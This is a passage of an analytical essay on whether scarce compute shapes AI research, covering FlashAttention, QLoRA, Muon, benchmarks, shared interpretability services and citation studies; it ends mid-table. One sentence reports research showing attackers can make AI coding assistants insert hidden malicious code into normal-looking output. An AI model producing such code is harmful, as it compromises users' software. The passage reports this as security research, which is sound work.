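On a medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2, this raised the number of operations in the attention calculation from 66.6 to 75.2 billion. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Complete training runs sped up less, because attention is only part of the computation. The table gives training times on eight A100s.

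| Software | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 21.0 days |
| Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | 4.7 days | 11.5 days |
| FlashAttention | 2.7 days | 6.9 days |

Megatron-LM is the fairer comparison, since NVIDIA had already optimised it heavily, and FlashAttention was still about 1.7 times as fast. FlashAttention's memory use also grows in proportion to the length of the text, not the square of the length, which makes it practical to train models on longer documents.

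PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, later added FlashAttention to its standard attention function. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of efficient attention methods, credits FlashAttention and its successors with making exact attention about as fast as approximate methods.

### QLoRA

Fine-tuning a model takes far more memory than running it. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reported that fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model requires more than 780 gigabytes. That is 12 bytes per parameter, because the GPUs have to hold each parameter, the current adjustment to it and a record of past adjustments. Holding all this would take at least ten A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The team, at the University of Washington, reduced the requirement to less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU.

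QLoRA builds on LoRA, a method from Microsoft researchers that freezes the original model and trains small additions to it. If X is the input to a layer and W is the layer's matrix of parameters, the output becomes:

XW + s × XL₁L₂

Here s is a fixed number, and L₁ and L₂ are thin matrices that the researcher trains. Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, which gives it about 16.8 million parameters. If L₁ is 4,096 by 16 and L₂ is 16 by 4,096, together they have about 131,000 parameters, less than 1 percent as many. Only the parameters in L₁ and L₂ need memory for adjustments.

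The frozen model would still take up 130 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. QLoRA reduces this to about 33 gigabytes by storing each parameter in 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Dettmers and colleagues spaced the values to match the bell-shaped distribution that trained parameters usually follow. The GPU converts the parameters back to 16 bits for each calculation, so the method saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

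The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on a single GPU. Its score on a chatbot benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, was 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's, but the researchers concluded that such benchmarks were not trustworthy. Their controlled comparisons are better evidence. In these, 4-bit fine-tuning matched 16-bit fine-tuning as long as the team added the thin matrices to every layer.

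Dettmers and colleagues built QLoRA into Hugging Face's software so other researchers could use it easily. QLoRA can fine-tune a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, such as the RTX 3090 that many academics own. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the memory saving disappears when people run the finished model, and describes a later method that addresses this.

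QLoRA probably helped compute-poor groups more than compute-rich ones. It let a student with one GPU fine-tune models that had been too large for that hardware, while a company with hundreds of A100s could already fine-tune them. FlashAttention, by contrast, speeds up everyone's training by a similar factor, so it leaves the gap between groups about as wide as before.

### Muon and the GPT-2 speed contest

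Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100s. Keller Jordan then started the contest, in which entrants tried to reach the same accuracy at predicting text in less time on the same hardware. The record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A three-minute run uses 0.4 GPU-hours, which costs less than a dollar at $1.50 per GPU-hour.

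Muon is an optimizer, the part of a training algorithm that decides how much to change each parameter. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts the changes to a whole matrix of parameters together. A few patterns of change across many parameters usually dominate these changes. Muon's developers suspected that weaker patterns also mattered for learning, so they designed Muon to make all the patterns about equally strong.

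Any matrix of changes M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds their strengths. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction a strength of about 1. Mathematicians call this orthogonalising the matrix. Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow, so Muon first shrinks M until no strength exceeds 1 and then applies this formula five times:

X → 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

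Each round leaves the directions unchanged and changes a strength x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. After five rounds, a strength of 0.9 becomes about 0.68 and a strength of 0.1 becomes about 0.71, so two directions that differed ninefold in strength end up almost equal. This approximation is accurate enough for training.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the Muon optimizer increased the contest's record speed by a factor of 1.35 in October 2024. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon. According to the contest participant varunneal, Jordan has said that he trusts only speedruns in optimizer research. These records are better evidence than most papers on optimizers offer, because any rival who could make AdamW work as well would have set a new record by switching back.

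### Moonshot's test and later use

A contest on such a small model could not show whether Muon would work on a large one. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested this in early 2025 and found that the original version lost much of its advantage as the company trained larger models on more text (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*).

Liu and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. First, some parameters kept growing during training until they became too large for the low-precision arithmetic. They fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Second, the size of Muon's changes depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change was √(1 ÷ max(A, B)), so a matrix whose longer side was 16 times as long received changes a quarter as large. They multiplied each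 change by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which cancels this effect and makes the changes roughly the same size as AdamW's.

They then trained models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to match its performance. Their fitted curves also suggest that the advantage shrinks by about 8 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, but the curves are so similar that this could be an error in the fit.

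Finally, Moonshot trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. The model has 16 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Training took about 10²³ operations, or roughly a year on eight H100s at 40 percent utilization. Partway through, the team compared Moonlight with a copy trained the same way but with AdamW. Moonlight scored 37.2 on a coding test, against 29.3 for the copy, but the two were almost equal on a general knowledge test and Moonlight was slightly worse on a reasoning test.

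Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the company trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. The developers of GLM 4.5 also adopted Muon, and DeepSeek used it for most parts of its V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives faster learning and greater stability as the reasons. PyTorch now offers both Jordan's and Moonshot's versions, and NVIDIA supports Muon in its software for large training runs.

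Using Muon at large scale took a good deal of engineering, because it needs the whole matrix at once and large training runs often split each matrix among many GPUs. *Dion* (2025) estimated that the distributed version then available would repeat much of its work on a model the size of Llama 3 405B. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot succeeded partly because its model had mostly small matrices and older training software happened to store them conveniently.

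### Whether the gains shrink as models grow

An optimizer can look good in a study because the researchers tuned it more carefully than its rival. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested this at Stanford by comparing AdamW with ten alternatives. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on varying amounts of text. For the smaller models, they tuned every optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no further change helped, then used the results to predict good settings for the largest.

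They measured an optimizer's speedup by estimating how much text AdamW would need to match that optimizer's final accuracy. If AdamW needed 14 billion tokens to match what Muon achieved with 10 billion, Muon's speedup was 1.4.

Much of the speedup that earlier studies reported for alternatives to AdamW came from poor tuning of AdamW. Wen and colleagues made AdamW twice as fast in one widely copied set-up by changing only the learning rate. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast. Muon and similar optimizers were the best, but their advantage fell from 1.4 times as fast for the smallest models to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer improved the average score on other benchmarks. Extrapolating from these results, the team predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

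Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at New York University disputed the decline in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They found that Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if they adjusted the settings correctly for each size. With incorrect adjustments, the gain quickly disappeared. They also showed that such comparisons are fragile because language models improve so slowly with compute that a 2 percent difference in the error measure can change the estimated compute by 40 percent.

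Results from larger models count against the prediction that Muon's advantage would disappear by 7 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. The gains grew with batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments, whereas AdamW did not improve with larger batches. Large batches let more GPUs share the work, so Muon may be most valuable to companies with thousands of GPUs, even though it came from a contest run on eight.

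Fewer training steps do not always mean less training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested diffusion models of up to 15 billion parameters, which generate data differently from most language models. Muon still made more progress per step, but its extra calculations cancelled some or all of the time saved. For language models, the evidence supports a modest saving, probably well below the twofold gain that Moonshot estimated.

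### Failed methods and hidden ones

FlashAttention, QLoRA and Muon are famous because they worked. Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers whose developers reported gains over AdamW, and nine of those gains were twofold or more. When the study appeared, Muon was the only one they could name that a model developer had used to train a leading model. In their tests, Sophia, which had a reported twofold gain, was not significantly faster than AdamW on models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

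To find out whether scarcity helps, someone would have to count failed projects as well as successful ones, which nobody has done. Suppose compute-poor groups try 1,000 efficiency projects and 10 of them change common practice, while compute-rich groups try 200 and 5 succeed. The poorer groups would have twice as many successes, but their success rate would be 1%, compared with 2.5% for the richer groups.

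Compute-rich groups also look for ways to save compute. Google researchers developed Reformer and Performer, and Facebook researchers developed Linformer, all approximate forms of attention that Dao and colleagues outperformed. Google researchers also developed Shampoo, the optimizer whose mathematics led to Muon. Companies have a strong financial reason to do this work, since cutting training costs by a tenth is worth far more to a lab that spends billions of dollars than to a university. They can also keep their best methods secret, so compute-poor groups' share of the published methods is probably larger than their share of all such methods.

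The successful teams were not especially poor by academic standards either. Dao and colleagues were mostly at Stanford, had eight A100s, started from code published by NVIDIA and acknowledged support from Google Cloud, Microsoft and Intel, among others. The typical academic in the 2024 hardware survey could use half as many GPUs, and few had access to H100s. Muon's developers used eight H100s at a time, and one of them, Yuchen Jin, supplied most of the GPU time. QLoRA needed little hardware but depended on a model that Meta had used far more compute to train.

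Richer groups then did much of the work of confirming that Muon was useful. Moonshot found and fixed faults that appeared only in larger models, so contest participants could not have discovered them on a model with 124 million parameters. Even the sceptical Stanford study used 128 of Google's AI chips, roughly equal to 12 H100s, through a Google programme for researchers. Its largest model had only 1.2 billion parameters, so it had to extrapolate to 7 billion.

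### What scarcity contributed

QLoRA is the clearest case of scarcity influencing research. It was designed to let people fine-tune large models on one GPU, which a company with enough hardware had little reason to work on. But scarcity explains the choice of problem better than the solution, which required a good understanding of statistics and GPU memory.

FlashAttention fits the view less well, because a well-equipped lab could also have developed it and would have had good reasons to. Slow memory limits both single machines and clusters of 10,000 GPUs, and Dao and colleagues wanted to train models on longer texts as well as to save time. NVIDIA had already written faster attention code for some uses.

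In Muon's case, the hardware limit was a rule of the contest. The rule made results comparable, and the short runs let participants test many ideas with little compute. Public records also exposed weak baselines. A company could get the same benefits by holding a similar contest among its own staff, with far more machines for trials.

More trials do not guarantee new ideas, though. The AI company Prime Intellect had AI agents work on the contest's optimizer track. The agents did some 10,000 runs using about 14,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to more than 10 weeks on an eight-GPU machine. They beat the human record by tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to devise new methods and needed new human records to keep improving.

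## Research that groups with little compute still do well

Besides efficient training methods, groups with little compute have produced theory, benchmarks, independent tests of company models, studies of how models work internally, and applications in other sciences. Most of this work needs far fewer GPUs than training a large model. The economic idea of comparative advantage helps explain why a compute-poor group might choose such work even when a company could do it faster.

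### A numerical example of comparative advantage

Suppose a company lab and a university group each build benchmarks and run studies that require training a large model. The hypothetical figures below are the number of months each group needs for each kind of project.

| | Company | University |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training study | 1 | 12 |
| Benchmark | 2 | 3 |

The university takes 12 times as long as the company to complete a training study, but only 1.5 times as long to make a benchmark. In the time each takes to make one benchmark, the company could complete two training studies and the university a quarter of one. The university therefore has a comparative advantage in benchmarks, meaning that it gives up less training research than the company does to make one.

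If both groups divide the year evenly between studies and benchmarks, the company completes six studies and three benchmarks, and the university completes half a study and two benchmarks, for a total of 6.5 studies and five benchmarks. If the university makes only benchmarks, it completes four. The company then needs to make only one to keep the total at five, and can complete ten studies in its other ten months. Together, the groups complete 3.5 more studies with the same amount of work.

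Researchers share such gains by publishing, as countries do by trading goods, so the university benefits from the extra studies only if the company publishes them. A company that uses public benchmarks but keeps its training research secret gets most of the benefit.

### Togelius and Yannakakis's advice to academics

Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), in *Choose Your Weapon*, discuss 13 options for academics who can't match the compute of companies such as OpenAI. The first is to give up on ambitious work and publish on minor technical questions. The second is to try large experiments anyway, which they think will usually fail. An academic might find $50,000 for cloud computing, but OpenAI's training run for a Minecraft agent used 720 V100 GPUs for nine days and cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Most experiments also fail the first time. Large projects also suit companies better because PhD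 students need first-author papers, and a project that occupies a whole team for years may produce only one paper.

Most of the other options avoid direct competition. Academics can work on toy problems or small models, analyse models that companies have released, or apply AI in a specialised field. Togelius and Yannakakis also warn that toy problems attract less attention and funding, released models may do badly on unfamiliar data, and the leading AI conferences are less likely to accept papers on specialised applications.

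They think academics' main comparative advantage is the freedom to try ideas that probably won't work. Their best example is deep learning, which came from researchers who kept working on neural networks despite good theoretical reasons to expect failure. They argue that universities should reward such risks and probably stop requiring grants for hiring and promotion, because grant reviewers tend to favour safe work on popular topics.

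The advice draws mainly on their own careers. Both are tenured professors who specialised in AI for video games, a field where large companies did little modern AI research. People who chose an obscure topic that stayed obscure are less likely to give career advice, so the article is weak evidence of how often the strategy works.

### Theory

A theorist can often find out why a method fails by working through a very simple case. Togelius and Yannakakis cite work by Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba on decision transformers, models that choose actions by imitating past behaviour that led to a desired reward. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 10 half the time and -20 the other half. Every past reward of 10 came from the gamble, so a model asked for a reward of 10 will gamble, even though the gamble's average reward is -5.

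Paster and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a toy gambling environment, which takes almost no compute. However, Togelius and Yannakakis attribute the work's influence to the improved method's results on harder problems that needed much more compute. Theory can identify a fault with little compute, but researchers may still need larger experiments to persuade others that the fault matters.

Older theoretical work is weaker evidence that groups with little compute still do well. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, count John Hopfield's 1982 neural network among the foundations of the field, and Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. But Hopfield did not have to compete with groups that had modern GPU clusters, because nothing like them existed in 1982.

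### Benchmarks and datasets

Making a benchmark takes careful checking and good judgement about what to test, but often little model training. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), seven researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago tested whether language models could fix real software problems. A US National Science Foundation grant and an Oracle research award supported their work.

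The team collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported problem and altered the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and required at least one test to go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the problem report and the code, and succeeds if its change passes the tests. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent, or about 45 tasks.

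According to the podcast episode *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, people largely ignored SWE-bench in October 2023, but it became the industry standard after the start-up Cognition launched its coding agent Devin. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks, in August 2024. Developers of leading models then routinely reported their scores on it, and the highest score reached 80.9 percent by February 2026. A small university team therefore set a target for companies with thousands of times its compute. The team still depended on those companies for most of the models it tested, and "budget constraints" led it to run GPT-4 on only a quarter of the tasks.

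### Independent evaluation and audit

Researchers can test a finished model without paying to train it. Outsiders also have less reason than the company that built the model to hide embarrassing results, an advantage that doesn't depend on compute. Togelius and Yannakakis recommend looking for ways to break commercial models, and argue that academics can publish work that a company would block to protect its reputation.

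Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code into output that still looked normal, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026). The team used computing time from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to compute, so its work used little compute only in comparison with building such an assistant. NSF presents the result as a newly discovered security risk but does not report any changes that developers made in response.

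Auditors may need access to a company's internal information more than they need compute. In its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR used internal evidence that no outside group could have obtained with more compute.

### Interpretability and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its output. They can often learn something from running the model on a few short texts, which takes very little processing. The main difficulty is memory. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A researcher needs at least 11 H100s with 80 gigabytes each to hold them, even for an experiment that lasts a few seconds.

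Many researchers therefore study weaker models. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Some researchers may prefer small models because they are easier to understand, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think hardware and engineering problems are part of the reason.

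The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service developed at Northeastern University, lets researchers study a model's internal values without running the model themselves. Researchers write a short program that specifies which values to read or change. Software called NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to a cluster where the model is already in memory. The cluster performs the operations as the model runs and returns only the requested results. In one demonstration, a few lines of code strengthened three internal units of a smaller Llama model, which then completed a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

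Many people can use the same copy of a model through NDIF because no experiment permanently changes it. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon needs a separate copy for each user because it lets them run any code. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, experiments on models with 3 billion parameters or more ran faster through NDIF than on a machine reserved for one user, even excluding the time that machine took to load the model.

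NSF gave Northeastern $9 million for NDIF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. At the prices Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2024, three machines with four H100s each, enough to run one copy of Llama 405B, would cost about $390,000. Buying that hardware for 100 groups would cost about $39 million. The $9 million somewhat understates NDIF's cost, because NDIF runs on clusters that NSF supports separately.

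NDIF's *The Fabric* offers free access to researchers and educators who work in the United States or with someone who does. They cannot use it to study models with secret parameters, such as GPT-4 or Claude. A lack of compute still limits most studies of neural networks to small models, according to *NDIF* (2026), a conference abstract about the project.

### Applications in other sciences

In applied work, knowledge of the field and access to its data can matter more than the size of the model. Togelius and Yannakakis point out that university researchers can also find expert partners in other departments. The example they know best is procedural content generation, the use of software to create game levels and other material automatically. They helped found this research area when few others were interested. Game developers later took it up, and AI researchers found it useful for creating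 varied environments in which to train agents. Both authors had a stake in the area, so they may overstate its importance.

Some applied research needs a lot of compute. NSF's examples include a model that identifies crop pests, which researchers trained on 134 million pairs of images and descriptions, and one that helps plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. Both teams used NAIRR computing time. Their comparative advantage came from agricultural and medical expertise, but they still needed more compute than many universities have.

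### Where groups with fewer resources work

If compute-poor groups specialise, they should publish on different topics from richer groups. Liang and Yu looked for this difference in natural language processing papers from 2010 to 2022, classing the top 10 percent of institutions as high-resource and the rest as low-resource. High-resource teams published more on growing topics, such as language models and text generation, while low-resource teams concentrated on topics that were losing share, such as machine translation and grammar correction.

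Liang and Yu also estimated the share of citations made because researchers had used the cited paper's methods, data or software. This share fell by about 0.6 percentage points a year when low-resource teams cited high-resource teams, compared with 0.1 points for all citations in the study. Liang and Yu suggest that low-resource teams were finding it harder to build on high-resource teams' work.

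Their measure of resources is weak, however. They had no data on compute, so they trained a model to predict each institution's research spending on computing, mainly from its publications and citations. The model explained only 41 percent of the variation in spending among US universities held out of the training data. Some "high-resource" institutions may simply be large or successful. The citation result also covers only citations to papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Citations to papers published elsewhere, such as the GPT-3 paper, are not counted, so the fall could partly reflect a move to methods from outside the archive.

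A topic can still be valuable when it loses share. The five topics that Liang and Yu found to be declining fastest included "resources and evaluation", which covers datasets and benchmarks. SWE-bench, which came out a year after their data ends, is an example of how influential such work can be.

Zhao and colleagues found that academic and industry research had become more alike, which seems to contradict the idea of separate niches. They compared how often academic and industry papers mentioned particular methods, tools, datasets and measures each year, using 17,783 papers from three leading language conferences between 2000 and 2022. Similarity rose gradually, then faster after 2018, when models such as BERT spread.

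Shared tools can explain much of this rise. Suppose academics mention BERT 80 times and method A 20 times, while companies mention BERT 80 times and method B 20 times. The measure that Zhao and colleagues used, cosine similarity, gives:

(80 × 80) ÷ (80² + 20²) = 0.94

The maximum is 1, so the groups look almost identical even if academics analyse BERT's errors and companies use it to build products. Zhao and colleagues also compared titles and abstracts and found a broadly similar trend, so shared tools are probably not the whole explanation. But they put all universities in one group, which could hide poorer universities moving away from industry's topics while richer ones moved closer.

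### Whether cheap topics are a cost of scarcity

Liang and Yu regard the difference in topics as a sign that resources limit what a team can study. On this view, good work on benchmarks or theory isn't evidence that compute is unimportant, because researchers chose those topics when they lacked compute, and nobody can see what they would have done with more.

Some of this work would arguably be worth doing with any amount of compute. Companies with enormous clusters adopted SWE-bench because they needed a better test, and the group that made it did not need a large cluster. With more GPUs, that group might even have started training models that companies could train better.

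In the numerical example, which side is right depends on how much the company publishes. Suppose a grant of GPUs cuts the university's time for a training study from 12 months to four. In the time it takes to make a benchmark, the university could now do three-quarters of a study, while the company could do two. If the company publishes everything, the university should continue to make benchmarks, and the grant adds nothing to the joint total. If the company keeps its studies secret, the university may have to do its own, and the grant lets it complete three a year instead of one. A shortage of compute therefore holds the field back more when companies publish less, as many now do.

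### Niches that are becoming more expensive

Of these kinds of research, evaluation is probably getting expensive fastest. SWE-bench already included a 300-task version because running the full set could cost too much. Its original tests gave a model one prompt per task, and the best results came with a limit of 13,000 tokens per prompt, or about 30 million tokens for the whole benchmark. Modern agents read files, run code and try again. If an agent reads 500,000 tokens on each of 500 tasks and researchers repeat the test five times, the total is 1.25 billion tokens, about 42 times as many. Lower prices per token may offset some of the increase.

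Checking the tasks has become expensive too. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. The company also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions, which meant the models had seen those solutions in training. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, an approach it calls "resource-intensive".

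University groups can still make influential benchmarks. John Yang, one of SWE-bench's creators and now a PhD student at Stanford, later released ProgramBench, on which every leading model scored zero at launch, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2*. Yang and others also developed SWE-smith, which automatically creates coding tasks by adding bugs to existing software. Princeton RSE's *NeurIPS spotlight* reports that they used it to make 50,000 training tasks and released them to help other researchers enter the field. Tools like SWE-smith reduce the work of making tasks, but groups still have to pay to run agents on the tasks.

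Interpretability research on the best open-weight models is also getting harder for small groups to do alone. A trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s. Small groups will increasingly need to use shared services like NDIF or study older and smaller models.

A lack of compute is less of a disadvantage in theory and some applied work, because proofs and good medical datasets don't have to get bigger as the largest models do. But theory would lose part of this advantage if the best way to find a proof were to run an expensive AI model for days.

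## How much of the citation gap is due to compute

At leading AI conferences, papers with company authors have received about three times as many citations as other papers. Companies' compute may have contributed to this gap, as may their talented researchers, private data and engineers. Based on a rough calculation from studies of hardware and citations, compute accounts for about 12 to 30 percent of the gap. This range is uncertain because most papers don't report their hardware, and better-equipped groups also differ from others in many other ways.

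### Foundation model papers

Hao and colleagues searched 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024 and identified 5,889 about foundation models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to extract each paper's hardware from the text. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

The accepted papers used a mean of 46 GPUs, far above the median of four, because a few projects were very large. Citations were plausibly more strongly related to processing speed than to the number of GPUs, since eight H100s provide far more compute than eight desktop cards. But Hao and colleagues show these relationships in charts without coefficients, so readers can't calculate how many more citations a given increase in hardware would predict.

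Their comparison also has few controls. It counts citations up to March 2025, when a paper from early 2022 had been out for about three years and one from late 2024 for only a few months. Newer papers tend to use faster chips, so this difference in age could hide part of the link between chip speed and citations. Well-funded institutions tend to have both fast chips and well-known researchers, which would exaggerate the link.

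The published summaries of the study differ on the main result. According to the paper's abstract, compute correlates with national funding and citations. In the abstract on the project's website, *Chasing Compute*, Hao, Huang and colleagues instead list national funding and the acceptance of individual papers, and do not mention citations. The evidence on acceptance is also weak. Rejected and withdrawn ICLR submissions used fewer GPUs on average than accepted papers, but the two distributions were very similar.

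Missing data are the study's largest problem, partly because GPT-4o mini missed some of the hardware that papers reported. In a check of the 312 survey papers, it found the hardware count in 116, while human readers found it in 172. The papers' authors could supply it for 288.

### Language papers

Chen and colleagues give more detailed estimates for language papers, based on each paper's hardware capability (the number of GPUs times their peak speed). In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top 20 percent of papers by capability accounted for 84 to 90 percent of all reported capability. These papers received 27 to 32 percent of citations and 20 to 33 percent of awards.

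Based on these shares, papers in the top fifth had, on average, 21 to 36 times the hardware of the rest but only 1.5 to 1.9 times the citations. This suggests that citations rise much more slowly than hardware. Extra hardware may still have had an effect, since the top fifth would have received only 20 percent of citations if hardware and citations were unrelated.

Chen and colleagues then compared similar papers, using 2,194 from 2020 to 2023 that reported both the GPU model and the number of GPUs. They ranked each paper by citations among papers from the same year and on the same topic, and fitted this model:

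citation percentile = β × log₁₀(capability) + conference and year + topic + team size + number of organisations + error

A tenfold increase in hardware capability was associated with a rise of 3.52 percentile points in citation rank (95 percent confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77). That would move a paper from the 50th percentile of its group to between the 53rd and 54th. A tenfold difference is large among these papers. Over the full period, the median paper's hardware had the peak speed of two A100s, while a paper at the 95th percentile for hardware speed had the equivalent of about 19.

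The estimate depends on which papers are used for comparison. When percentiles came from OpenAlex, a publication database that compares papers across a broader field, the estimate fell to 1.26 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most papers at leading language conferences may already rank high in that broader field, which would leave less room for differences between them.

The two studies also disagree about which hardware feature matters. Chen and colleagues found that citations were more consistently linked to the number of GPUs than to whether the chips were new. Hao and colleagues found a stronger link for processing speed than for the number of GPUs, but they did not make the same adjustments for year and topic.

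Awards provide some evidence that does not depend on citations. Papers that used ten times as many GPUs had 1.7 times the odds of winning an award (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.4). Newer chips were not clearly linked to awards. Only 111 of the 5,357 papers in this comparison won one, so a few different decisions by award committees could have changed the estimate considerably.

### The effect of doubling the hardware

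Chen and colleagues also estimated the effect on the number of citations. Tenfold capability went with 18.8 percent more citations by one method and 61.2 percent more by another. Few groups can increase their hardware tenfold, so the effect of doubling it is more useful. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301, the formula is:

increase from doubling = e^(0.301 × coefficient) − 1

Doubling compute is associated with about 5 percent more citations by the first method (coefficient 0.1719, confidence interval roughly 2 to 8 percent) and about 15 percent more by the second (coefficient 0.4775, confidence interval roughly 10 to 21 percent).

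The estimates differ because they describe different kinds of average. The lower one comes from a model of log(citations + 1), which measures proportional changes and limits the influence of a few highly cited papers. The higher one comes from a Poisson model, which estimates the average number of citations and gives those papers much more weight.

In a hypothetical example, nine of ten papers produced with modest hardware have 9 citations each, and the tenth has 99. Ten papers produced with better hardware have the same counts, except that the most cited has 199. The average rises from 18 citations to 28, or by 56 percent. The logarithmic method gives an increase of only 7 percent, because nine of the ten citation counts are the same in both groups.

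The actual data show a similar pattern. Papers in the top fifth by capability were 2.14 times as likely as others to be in the top 5 percent by citations, but only 1.53 times as likely to be in the top 20 percent. Better hardware may therefore raise the chance of a very successful paper more than it improves a typical one. The 15 percent estimate suits a funder who wants the most citations in total, while the 5 percent estimate is a better guide to what a typical group can expect.

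### Low R-squared and the size of an effect

Adding hardware to the model of citation percentiles raised its R-squared by only 0.0042, which means that hardware accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation in percentiles beyond what the other variables explained. Hardware is therefore a poor predictor of which papers will succeed, but this result doesn't show how much a paper would gain from more hardware.

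If a lottery gave half of all papers ten times as much compute as the other half, and this raised their average citation rank by 10 percentile points, the R-squared would be only 3 percent. That effect is almost three times the one Chen and colleagues found. Citation percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so their variance is about 833, and the 10-point gap accounts for 10² ÷ 4 = 25 of it. Most of the variation would be among papers with the same compute.

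R-squared also depends on how much hardware varies. If every group had the same number of GPUs, hardware would explain none of the variation in citations, even if an extra GPU would help each group a lot. The estimates imply that, after the adjustments, hardware typically differed by only about a factor of three.

The other variables also explained little. In a slightly smaller sample, conference, year, topic and team structure together accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in citation percentiles. Adding the authors' past citations, publishing experience and related measures raised this to 13 percent. These measures predicted citations much better than hardware did.

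### The same researchers at companies and universities

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) compared company and university papers by the same people. Among papers from leading AI conferences, those with corporate involvement averaged 115 citations over five years and the rest averaged 38. Much of this threefold gap could reflect which researchers work with companies.

To reduce this problem, Yue identified 3,965 AI researchers who listed both a company and a university on the same paper. One was Joelle Pineau, who worked at McGill University and Facebook. In 2018 she wrote with industry colleagues about the reliability of reinforcement learning research, and with university colleagues about controlling a smart wheelchair. Yue compared papers by the same researcher from the same year, so lasting differences in ability and most changes over a career could not explain the results.

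The comparison measures corporate involvement by the share of a paper's author affiliations that are companies. It also adjusts for the university and for the experience of the researcher's co-authors. The main outcome is field-weighted citations, a paper's citations divided by the average for papers in the same field and year.

Papers with only company authors received an estimated 12 to 44 percent more field-weighted citations than papers with no company authors, depending on the method. The 12 percent estimate is low partly because that method adds one to each paper's citation score before taking the logarithm. The median score was only about 1, so adding one roughly doubles it and makes the proportional gain look smaller. For a paper with the median score, the 12 percent estimate implies a gain of about 26 percent.

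The largest gains were again among the most successful papers. Full corporate involvement raised the chance of being in the top 1 percent by about 64 percent and the chance of being in the top half by 11 percent. These results resemble the hardware estimates, although corporate involvement includes much more than GPUs.

### How much of the gap remains

On a log scale, the original gap between 115 and 38 citations is ln(115 ÷ 38), or about 1.11. Dividing each of Yue's estimates by 1.11 gives roughly the share of the gap that remains when comparing papers by the same researcher.

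| Citation measure | Method | Estimated difference in logs | Share of original gap |
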